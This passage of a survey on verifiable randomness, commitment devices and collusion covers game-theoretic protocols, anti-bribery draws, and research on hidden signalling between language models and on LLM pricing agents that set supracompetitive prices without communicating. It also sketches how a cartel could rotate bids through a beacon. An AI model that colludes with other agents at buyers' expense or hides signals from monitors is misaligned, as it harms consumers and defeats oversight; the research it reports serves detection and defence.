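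If the adviser used the three pairs of instructions equally often, the average payoff would fall to 5, but a player told to yield would strictly prefer to obey, since yielding would be worth 4 and daring 3.5. Under either plan the advice must stay private, because if the players could see each other's instructions, each would be tempted to dare whenever both were told to yield.

### Replacing the adviser

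Two players with unlimited computing power cannot replace the adviser by talking to each other. Imre Bárány showed that their payoffs would still be averages of Nash payoffs, and that it takes at least four participants to do better. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, avoid this limit by assuming that neither player can break encryption. For Chicken, the players first write the adviser's lottery as a list of four equally likely pairs, with "both yield" appearing twice. They then proceed as follows:

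1. Player 1 shuffles the list, encrypts the two halves of each pair separately, and sends everything to player 2, with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the agreed list.
2. Player 2 picks a position and re-encrypts player 1's half of that pair, so that it looks different but still decrypts to the same action. Player 2 sends it back, with a proof that it came from the list.
3. Player 1 decrypts it to learn its own instruction. It then opens all of player 2's halves, in their shuffled order.
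4. Player 2 reads the half at the position it picked.

Player 1 can't tell which position player 2 picked. Player 2 sees three instructions to yield and one to dare among its own halves. If it picked an instruction to yield, it can't tell which of the three is paired with an instruction for player 1 to dare, so it learns no more than the adviser would have told it.

The protocol takes five messages and about 1.5*nk* re-encryptions, where *n* is the number of pairs and *k* is a security parameter. For four pairs and a *k* of 128, that is about 770 re-encryptions.

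Player 1 learns its instruction first and could quit if it disliked the instruction. Quitting would give it an advantage in a coin toss, but here the players still have to play Chicken afterwards. Dodis and colleagues have the other player respond with the action that holds the quitter to its lowest payoff. In Chicken that action is to dare, which leaves the quitter with at most 2. The threat is credible because daring is also the best response to a player that yields. In some other games, punishing the quitter would also hurt the punisher.

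Hubáček and Park (2014), in *Cryptographically Blinded Games*, extend the idea to coarse correlated equilibria, in which each player decides whether to follow the advice before hearing it. A player that declines must choose an action without hearing the advice. Their protocol encrypts the advice so that players cannot read it and then change their minds. Requiring players to decide in advance enlarges the set of equilibria only if some player has at least three actions. With two actions, a player that declines and always dares departs from the advice only when the advice was to yield, and the definition of an ordinary correlated equilibrium already rules out a gain from that.

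The smart contracts that Barakbayeva and colleagues designed for this purpose add deposits. Player 1 first obtains a secret random number from a group, as described earlier, and the number determines its action. Player 1 then prepares a shuffled list of actions for player 2 in the right proportions. If player 1 must yield, the list is yield, yield, dare. If player 1 must dare, the list is yield, yield, yield, because a shorter list would reveal player 1's action.

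Player 2 uses oblivious transfer to read one entry of its choice from the list, without seeing the others or revealing which one it read. After both players have acted, they disclose their secrets, and player 2 can claim player 1's deposit if the list was wrong.

At the prices Barakbayeva and colleagues assume, the fees come to about $4.30 if both players are honest. The advice raises the players' combined payoff by about 1.17 over independent mixing, so it is worth buying only if a unit of payoff is worth more than about $3.70. A dispute adds $0.017 or more per list entry, which becomes expensive when the odds require long lists. A second version uses succinct proofs, which are short and quick to check however long the list is. With these proofs, a dispute costs $14.12 in total, which is cheaper than the first version for lists of 578 entries or more. The second version also lets player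 2 check the list before acting rather than after.

Both versions use a 254-bit elliptic curve that supports pairings, one of the methods on the NSA's list. A player who could compute discrete logarithms on this curve could read the whole list as player 2, or forge the succinct proofs as player 1.

### Public instructions backed by deposits

With private advice, the players still get less than 6 each, because a player that knows the other will yield can gain 1 by daring. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) suggests that players commit to destroy something worth more than 1 to them if they don't follow the advice. The advice then no longer has to be secret.

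Hubáček and Yeo turn this into a protocol that works even if the smart contract cannot see what the players do:

1. Both players lock deposits in the contract and agree on the times of the remaining steps.
2. The contract uses a beacon value to draw a pair of actions from an agreed lottery, and publishes both actions.
3. The players act, on the blockchain or elsewhere.
4. Each reports whether the other followed its instruction, and both reports arrive at the same time. The contract returns a player's deposit if the other player confirms its obedience, and destroys it otherwise.

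The deposit equals the player's highest possible payoff in the game, minus the lowest payoff the lottery might assign it, plus 1. If the lottery always selects (6, 6), the deposit is 7 − 6 + 1 = 2, so a player that dares gains 1 but loses the deposit of 2. The paper's worked example uses a deposit of 10, which is far more than necessary. If the lottery can also select (7, 2) and (2, 7), the deposit has to be 6.

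A lottery that always selects 6, 6 doesn't need random numbers, since the deposits alone keep the players to that outcome. The draw is useful when the players want to take turns at unequal outcomes, as with the item that only one of them can have.

Hubáček and Yeo restrict the lottery to Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In Chicken this excludes only the crash, where both players dare. If the contract told both to dare, they would agree to do something else and then each falsely confirm that the other had obeyed. If the draw gives player 1 a payoff of 7 and player 2 a payoff of 2, player 1 would refuse to change because any other pair of actions would leave it worse off.

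That argument leaves out side payments, which smart contracts make easy. After a draw of 7, 2, the players could agree to both yield and have player 2 pay player 1 2 units. They would end with 8 and 4, so both would gain. If the payoffs are money, only 6, 6 is safe from such deals, because its total of 12 is the highest.

The reports are a weaker part of the protocol. Each player's report affects only the other's deposit, so a player has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. Every combination of reports is therefore an equilibrium of the last step, including one in which both players always confirm each other. If the players expected that equilibrium, the deposits would deter nobody. The contract can't fix this by destroying both deposits whenever anyone complains, because a victim would then lose its own money by reporting the cheat. Hubáček and Yeo rely on reputation to favour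 honest reports, so their protocol for selecting an equilibrium still depends on the players choosing the right one at the last step. A contract that can observe the actions itself avoids this problem.

### Extortion with the deposits

After the game, each player controls whether the other gets its deposit back. Either player could therefore demand payment for confirming that the other obeyed. Without further commitment, the threat is weak, since the extorter could take the payment and still have the deposit destroyed. The extorter can fix this by locking a larger sum in a second contract, which returns the money only if the extorter keeps its word.

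Hubáček and Yeo point out that this second contract lets the victim make a threat of its own. The extorter can't recover the locked sum until the victim has responded, so the victim can demand a payment for responding and back that demand with another contract. If each side keeps matching the other's moves, the extorter runs out of money first unless it started with more than the victim.

They conclude that the protocol is safe from extortion if every outcome in the lottery pays both players equally, as 6, 6 does. After an outcome of 7, 2, the richer player can win the contest. In their model, it could demand up to the other's payoff of 2 or the cost of going to court, whichever is lower, because the victim would sue over a higher demand.

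This safety depends on neither player having money beyond its deposit and its payoff from the game. That assumption would fail if a large company's agent were bargaining with a small firm's. Going to court also requires knowing who is behind each key.

The reports have to be simultaneous for a similar reason. A player that reported first would lose its power over the other player's deposit while its own was still at risk. To avoid relying on exact timing, each player can encrypt its report in a time-lock puzzle, which is slow to solve for the same reason as a delay function. Neither player can then read the other's report before the deadline, and the contract can open both afterwards even if a player refuses to help.

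### Programs that run each other

The players can also submit programs that inspect each other. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but a program that runs its opponent and responds to the result can cooperate with differently written code. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed one that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs run each other in turn until one cooperates outright.

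With three players, however, each program has to run two others, which each run two more. If ε is 0.1, the process has only an 11% chance of ever finishing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program works as follows:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
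2. If *T* is 0, it plays its opening action.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, with between 1 and *T* numbers missing from the start.
4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game with *T* rounds, and chooses its action from that history.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Then *T* is 2. The program runs every player's program on the sequence starting at 0.04, where *T* is 0, and then on the sequence starting at 0.35, where *T* is 1. This gives it a history of two rounds. Every run has a smaller *T* than the run that started it, so the process always ends. Storing results for reuse keeps the expected running time finite.

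In Chicken, a program could yield as long as everyone has yielded in the simulated history, and dare otherwise. A rival program that begins to dare in some round gains 1 if that round is the real one, which has probability ε. Otherwise its opponent dares in response, and it gets at most 2 instead of 6. Since the rival can't tell a simulated round from the real one, deviating lowers its expected payoff for any ε below 0.8.

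Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such programs, meaning a result that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. For a small enough ε, the programs can support any average payoffs that the players could reach with shared random draws, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In Chicken, that lowest payoff is 2.

A beacon could supply the shared sequence, but only after the players have submitted their programs. If a player knew the sequence beforehand, it would know the real value of *T* and could submit a program that dares only at that value. All the simulations use smaller values, so the opponent would never see the deviation. The programs must also be unable to look up the beacon while they run, because a program that compared its input with the published value could recognise a shortened sequence and behave well only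 in simulations.

Instead of running its opponent, a program can search for a proof of what the opponent will do, though Cooper and colleagues consider this difficult or impossible for a large neural network. The theory has become easier to verify. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers both kinds of program in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. AI agents wrote most of the lines in about two months.

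### Why the random numbers have to be shared

Without a shared sequence, each program draws its own numbers and gets its own *T*. A program can then use one of its private numbers to misbehave in, say, three quarters of all games. An opponent that simulates it on other numbers will also see misbehaviour, and punish it, about three quarters of the time, but not necessarily in the games where it really happens.

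In Chicken this is still enough of a deterrent. A program that dares in a small share *q* of games gains about *q*, but its opponent dares in about the same share, which reduces the first program's payoff by about 4*q*.

Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces in which the deterrent fails without a shared random sequence. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. With a shared sequence, the other two would hire lawyers in the same rounds that the defector defects, so defecting would yield 9 instead of 10. With separate sequences, suppose one pirate defects three quarters of the time and each of the others independently hires a lawyer three quarters of the time. Both hire lawyers in only 9 rounds out of 16, and the defector averages 10.75. If the others punish by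 defecting instead, the defector still averages about 10.66.

More elaborate simulations don't help in the pirate game. To catch a program that misbehaves only in its deepest runs, another program has to run deeper. But that second program could misbehave in its own deepest runs, so the first would have to run deeper than the second. Each would have to run deeper than the other often enough to deter defection, which is impossible. Cooper and colleagues use this argument to prove that no programs of this kind can keep all three pirates cooperating without shared randomness if they learn about each other only through simulation.

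### Commitment by everyone

Agents can make conditional commitments without simulating each other, but they must define those commitments carefully to avoid conflicts. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises. The shops can avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the text of the other's commitment instead of the action it produces. Each advertisement would then have to give a definite price in response to every advertisement the competitor might publish.

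In their general construction, each player submits a lottery over pairs of actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two lotteries match, a fixed rule adds the numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw a pair of actions from the lottery. As in Blum's coin toss, the draw is fair if either player picks its number uniformly at random, so the players don't need an outside randomness beacon. If the lotteries differ, both players use their fallback actions. Either player may also play the game without committing.

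In Chicken, both players would name dare as the fall-back, so a player that names a different lottery gets at most 2. Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least this kind of minimum is an equilibrium. Such commitments can do more than an adviser. In another of their games, two players can each fight or give way, with these payoffs:

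| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so in the only correlated equilibrium both fight and get 2 each. With matching commitments, they can let a random draw decide who gives way, and each gets 5 on average.

### Too many equilibria

The theorem also covers bad agreements. In Chicken, suppose both players name a lottery in which they crash two thirds of the time and both yield otherwise. Each expects a payoff of 2, and neither can do better by naming something else, so this is also an equilibrium. The original game has three equilibria, but the game with commitments has infinitely many. Their payoffs range from 2 each to 6 each and include every fair and unfair division in between.

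A single leader avoids this problem. If only player 1 can commit, it commits to dare and player 2 yields, so player 1 gets 7 and player 2 gets only 2. When both can commit on equal terms, neither has the leader's advantage, but they need another way to choose among the possible agreements. Firms in that position could agree on high prices.

Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so by chance, but likely to if they talk first. Talk is more reliable here than in the experiments where language models did not do what they had announced, because a player that names one contract and signs another gets only the fall-back, and so has little to gain by lying.

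Someone could also design the rules so that only good outcomes remain. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, and contrasts this with the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues. The players or their platform's operator must still adopt such a protocol, and efficiency alone doesn't determine whether the payoffs are (7, 2) or (2, 7).

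The choice is easier when the players agree on the best outcome. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose they get 4 each for the stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who isn't sure the other will hunt it will choose the hare. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, 2026) presents a device for AI agents that cannot read each other's code. Each agent attests that it will cooperate or defect, and the device binds the agents based on these attestations.

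One rule that would work without random numbers is for the device to make both agents hunt the stag if both attest cooperation, and hunt hares otherwise. Attesting cooperation then yields 4 instead of 3 if the other agent does the same, and makes no difference if it doesn't. Ondras proves in Lean that attesting cooperation is never worse than attesting defection in any two-player stag hunt, or in a broad class of larger ones. Mutual cooperation is also the only equilibrium in which no agent could do better without another doing worse.

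The proof assumes that every agent uses the device. In a stag hunt an agent has little reason to refuse, but in Chicken it might stay out, hoping for the payoff of 7. The proof also assumes that each attestation reflects what the agent intends to do. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* isolates this as the only trust assumption in such a proof. Lean can check everything that follows from that assumption, but sealed hardware, a deposit or some other outside guarantee has to make it true.

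## Collusion: what verifiable randomness prevents and what it helps

Collusion means that parties who should act independently coordinate at someone else's expense. For example, sellers may agree to charge high prices, or an inspector may take a bribe from the firm it inspects. Verifiable randomness makes overseers harder to bribe, but it can help a cartel just as easily, because a random draw that lets two agents take turns fairly can also let two sellers take turns overcharging.

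### Assigning overseers by lot

A firm that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment there. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The treatment assigned auditors to plants at random and changed how they were paid. Auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. Because the treatment combined both changes, the experiment doesn't show what random assignment achieves alone.

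Evidence from Madagascar better isolates the effect of the random draw. At the country's main port, about 16 inspectors check the import declarations that customs brokers file, and official rules require a computer to assign each declaration to an inspector at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) looks for brokers and inspectors who were paired more often than chance would explain. It finds that the assignment of 10% of declarations broke the rules. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. The researchers did not see bribes directly, but they estimate that the port would have collected 3% more tax without the scheme.

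Customs then asked an outside organisation to make the draw with its own software, which almost eliminated the irregular pairings, but they returned within months. Customs IT staff had withheld 7.2% of declarations from the draw, apparently by briefly switching off the step that sent them to the outside organisation.

A randomness beacon and a published rule would let anyone check the draws, but wouldn't reveal that a declaration had been left out. Customs would also have to number declarations as brokers file them and publish a digest of the list before the beacon value appears. A broker who benefits from an omission won't report it, so the port should release goods only after its system verifies a proof of the draw.

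Governments have also used lotteries to award contracts, and *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) reviews the evidence. In Ecuador, political connections helped firms win contracts that officials awarded at their discretion, but not those awarded by lottery. In Bangladesh, larger bidders created extra firms to improve their odds, much as a leader might register extra keys.

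A lottery also makes no use of what officials know about the bidders. As a compromise, an official could name the two best firms and let a third party draw one. If the best firm would charge 100 and the next best 106, the draw adds 3 to the average cost. If bribery would otherwise add 20 to one contract in five, or 4 on average, the draw is worth it. This assumes the draw ends the bribery, but a firm might still pay to be one of the two named.

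Estache and colleagues also consider letting officials choose a single firm if they accept a random audit. The agency has to commit to these audits, as in an inspection game, because it will be tempted to stop auditing once the audits deter corrupt officials.

A committee is harder to bribe than a single overseer. If a briber controls a fifth of a large pool of reviewers, a single reviewer drawn at random is corrupt 20% of the time, but a 15-member committee drawn at random has a corrupt majority only about 0.4% of the time. If the briber controls a third of the pool, the committee's risk rises to 8.8%.

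A VRF can also hide who is on the committee. Each reviewer serves if the draw from their own registered key is below a threshold. Reviewers publish their proofs only when they vote, so a briber doesn't know in advance whom to approach. The committee's size varies from draw to draw, which the agency has to account for when it sets the threshold.

### Hidden signals in random choices

Random choices can also help colluders communicate. Many cryptographic protocols require a participant to pick a random string, and nobody else can tell how it was picked. Two bidders could agree beforehand that a string ending in 0 means "I will bid high". A bidder can keep generating strings until one has the right ending, which takes two attempts on average for one binary digit and about a thousand for ten. Adding cryptography to an auction can therefore give bidders a new secret channel.

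Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, start from two facts that seem to make the problem hopeless. Secure protocols need a lot of randomness, and nobody can reliably detect hidden messages where there is enough randomness. Their solution is to leave the players nothing to choose except their moves in the game:

1. Before the game, the players jointly generate all the keys and random numbers they will need. They can hide signals at this stage, but nobody has seen any cards yet, so they learn nothing they couldn't have told each other beforehand.
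2. Each player's secret key depends partly on random strings that the other players hand over in sealed physical envelopes. Everyone puts their envelopes on the table before anyone opens one, so no player can use an envelope to pass on what it has just learned.
3. During the game, all messages are public, and there is only one valid message for each move a player might make. The player attaches a special zero-knowledge proof, of which only one version is acceptable. The honest players stop the game if a check fails.

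The envelopes keep a player's secret key from any accomplice, who could otherwise use it to extract hidden information from the player's proofs.

Lepinski and colleagues prove that public messages alone can't prevent collusion in every game. In their example, a dealer privately gives player 1 three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Player 1 publicly guesses the colour of the first card, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. If player 1 always guesses correctly and can't send hidden signals, player 2 can be right only half the time. But if the dealing takes place entirely through public messages, players 1 and 2 can share their secrets beforehand. Player 2 can then decode everything meant for player 1 and always guess correctly.

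The method doesn't stop players from signaling during the game. A poker player can still signal with a bet, a cough or a pause before playing. The method also requires a game of fixed length in which everyone sees every move.

The same principle applies to the protocols for mixed commitments. A VRF leaves the leader no choice of output, but its elliptic-curve proof depends on a number *k*, and the leader could hide a signal in the proof because nobody can check how *k* was picked. A hash chain avoids this because only one value is valid at each step. Neither method prevents collusion if two agents secretly share their keys, because each can then predict the other's draws while both appear to randomise independently.

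### Signals between language models

A language model can word the same reply in many ways, so its choice of words can carry hidden signals. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls a company's server and tries to smuggle out a model's weights inside ordinary replies. In the proposed defence, the company logs every prompt, reply and random seed. A trusted server re-runs a random sample and flags words that the model was unlikely to produce with the logged seed. The attacker must not be able to predict which replies the trusted server will check.

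For a model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. An attacker can still hide some information because of small numerical differences between runs. Karvonen and colleagues found that when a re-run produces a different token, there are usually only two or three alternatives.

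That is strong protection for a very large file, but colluding bidders need to send very little. Half a percent of a 4,000-character reply is 20 characters, enough to state a price. The check is also designed for cases where the server is compromised but the model is not. If a company trains or prompts its own model to signal to a rival, a re-run produces the same signal and the reply passes.

Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, tries to limit the model's own choices too. A small program accepts a message only if it follows a fixed format and comes with evidence that the agent applied the agreed rules. An agent choosing among four equally acceptable plans can hide two bits of information in its choice. Letting a public random value choose the plan removes that channel and prevents the agent from regenerating plans to get one that sends the right signal.

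In the strictest tests, programs trained to recover the hidden information did no better than guessing. Stronger programs might do better, and leaks were larger in planning and tool-use tasks under less strict conditions. Proving each message also took a median of 27.5 seconds. More fundamentally, a public draw can settle only choices the agent doesn't need to make itself. A seller, for example, has to be free to set its price, and it can use that price as a signal.

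### Rotating bids with a public draw

A cartel that agrees on a rule in advance may need little communication afterwards. In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment used the phases of the moon to decide which of them would submit the low bid. Each firm knew when to bid low and when to bid high, according to Time's *The Great Conspiracy*. The scheme lasted about seven years and covered bids worth more than $175 million a year, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017). Even with this rule, the firms met 25 times in a single year. The bids looked competitive, but the firms came under suspicion when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, noticed that supposedly secret bids were identical.

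A randomness beacon would work better than the phases of the moon for deciding which cartel member wins a contract. Five firms could agree on a secret, hash it with the beacon value for the day of each tender, and use the result to pick the winner. Outsiders would see no pattern, the firms could give larger members better odds, and they wouldn't have to meet again.

A cartel is also slightly easier to sustain with random turns than with a fixed rotation. Suppose each contract brings the winner a profit of 30 at the cartel's price, and the cartel collapses if a firm wins out of turn. Cheating yields 30 now, while staying loyal yields an average of 6 from each later contract. With a discount factor of δ per contract, a firm stays loyal if 6δ/(1 − δ) is at least 30, so δ must be at least 0.833. In a fixed rotation, a firm that has just won must wait through four contracts before its next turn.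 This makes it more tempted to cheat, so the cartel needs a δ of at least 0.857.

Colluding firms can also use a public draw to decide when to punish suspected cheating. Suppose firms can't see each other's prices, and sales are poor in 10% of weeks when everyone is loyal but in 60% when someone cheats. Cheating gains a firm 10, and a price war costs each firm 50. Starting a war after every poor week would deter cheating but cost each loyal firm an average of 5 a week. If the firms use a beacon value to start a war after only 40% of poor weeks, the expected loss from cheating rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 50, or 10, just enough to cancel the gain, and the average cost to loyal firms falls to 2. Sharing the draw also means that all the firms cut prices in the same week. With private draws, one might start alone and appear to be cheating.

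The same arrangement leaves strong evidence if a member confesses. Prosecutors in the 1950s relied on executives who testified in exchange for immunity. A member of a beacon cartel could hand over the secret, and investigators could recompute who was due to win each contract. The record has to be long enough that a false accuser couldn't find a matching secret by trying many candidates (grinding). With five firms and 20 contracts, finding a match would take about 10^14 attempts, which is feasible. With 50 contracts, it would take about 10^35.

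### High prices without threats

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for schemes in which firms keep prices high by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word more loosely for any prices above the competitive level, but warns regulators against equating such prices with collusion in the stricter sense. A mixed strategy can keep prices above the competitive level without any punishment.

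*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers with no costs. Each sets a price between 0 and 1, the most the buyer will pay, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. If they set their prices only once and at the same time, competition drives both prices almost to 0.

Now suppose they play many rounds and seller 1 uses a no-regret learning algorithm. Over time, such an algorithm earns on average at least about as much as the best single price would have. Seller 2 draws its price from the same distribution every round and never reacts to seller 1, so it can't be making a threat.

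Even a crude distribution raises prices. If seller 2 picks any price from 0 to 1 with equal probability, seller 1 can charge *x* and make the sale with probability 1 − *x*. Its expected profit, *x*(1 − *x*), peaks at 0.25 when it charges 0.5. Seller 2 makes the sale the other half of the time at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

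Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed seller 2's best price distribution, under which each seller earns about 0.37 and the buyer pays about 0.74. If prices can take any value, seller 2 can get these results by charging at least *x* with probability 0.368/*x*, for every *x* from 0.368 to 1. Seller 1 then expects to earn *x* × 0.368/*x*, or 0.368, from every price in that range. Putting slightly more probability on prices near 1 makes a price just below 1 seller 1's best choice. At that price, seller 1 makes 37% of the sales, and seller 2 makes the rest at an average price of 0.58.

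Seller 2 could win a single round at a much higher profit by charging slightly less than seller 1, but if it did so regularly, the algorithm would learn to undercut it. Seller 2 therefore has a reason to keep to its distribution even if nobody verifies its draws. In a one-off sale, it would need to prove that it was bound to the distribution. A verifiable draw could then help both sellers gain at the buyer's expense.

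A ban on threats would not prevent any of this. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use certain common learning algorithms. A regulator could test each seller's records for regret, as earlier researchers proposed. Seller 2 would fail, because it earns 0.37 a round when a fixed price just below seller 1's would have earned almost 1 against the same prices. Seller 1 would pass, so the regulator has to test both.

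### What pricing agents do in experiments

Language-model agents can reach high prices without a beacon or a deliberate price distribution. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), each agent set a price in every period and then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers compared prices over the last 50 periods with the competitive price and the price a monopolist would charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, and that apparently harmless changes to the prompt affected how far above it they went. The agents' written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars.

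*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports a similar experiment with later models. The table gives its results for two sellers. A score of 0 means the competitive price, and a score of 1, on the usual definition, means the monopoly price. Prompt B emphasized competition more.

| Model | Prompt | Runs | Median score | Rounds above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | 5 | 0.54 | 100% |
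| GPT-5 | B | 5 | 0.36 | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A | 3 | 1.14 | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | B | 3 | 1.05 | 99.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had a median score of −3.11 with prompt B and sold below cost in most runs. Models from more than one company set high prices, though there were few runs and newer models may behave differently.

Collusion between AI agents was also easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents raised prices by 57% when they ran on GPT-5-mini and by 22% when they ran on DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt told patient agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices ended 29% below the benchmark. But pairing a large model with a small one could strengthen collusion, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed.

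In these experiments, the agents coordinate through their prices. Checking how a model sampled its words would not stop that, because the high price is its genuine output. By contrast, an agent would probably need a random-number tool to draw prices from the fixed distribution that works against a learning algorithm, because language models randomise badly unaided.

### Proofs that a briber can check

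A proof that lets the public verify a random draw can also let a briber verify it. Suppose an inspector's VRF draw calls for no visit to a certain firm this month, and she offers to sell the firm that information. Without a proof, the firm would have to take her word for it. If she holds the VRF key, she can show the firm a valid proof as soon as the beacon value appears, long before she has to publish it. A member of a secretly selected committee could likewise prove to a briber that she has a vote to sell.

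Designers of voting systems face the same problem, because a voter who can prove how she voted can sell her vote. To prevent this, Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra proposed receipt-free voting in 1994. Such systems aim to prove that the total is correct without giving voters evidence of their own choices that they could show to others. An inspection agency could do something similar when the public needs to check only the total number of visits, but a follower who wants to check a particular draw needs evidence about that draw.

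One possible remedy is a designated-verifier proof, which Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo introduced in 1996. The inspector proves to her supervisor that either the draw is correct or she knows the supervisor's secret key. The supervisor knows that nobody else has the key, so he concludes that the draw is correct. A briber can't rely on the proof, because the supervisor could have produced it himself.

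This fails if the inspector can give the briber her own VRF key, which would let him compute the draws. The agency should therefore keep the key in sealed hardware or split it among several officials, and tell the inspector only where to go.

The agency could also make it risky for an inspector to show anyone her proof early. A smart contract could pay part of her deposit to anyone who submitted the proof before its release date, so she would have to trust the briber not to claim the money. A sophisticated inspector could avoid that risk by using a zero-knowledge proof to convince the briber that she held a valid proof without handing it over.

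Even an inspector who can't prove her tips can build a reputation for accuracy. If a firm faces a 30% chance of a visit each month, someone who always predicts "no visit" has only a 1.4% chance of being right for a whole year. An inspector whose tips are right every month, including those that warn of a visit, soon becomes believable, and the firm can wait to pay her until each tip has come true. The agency can limit what she can sell by telling her about each visit only on the morning it takes place.
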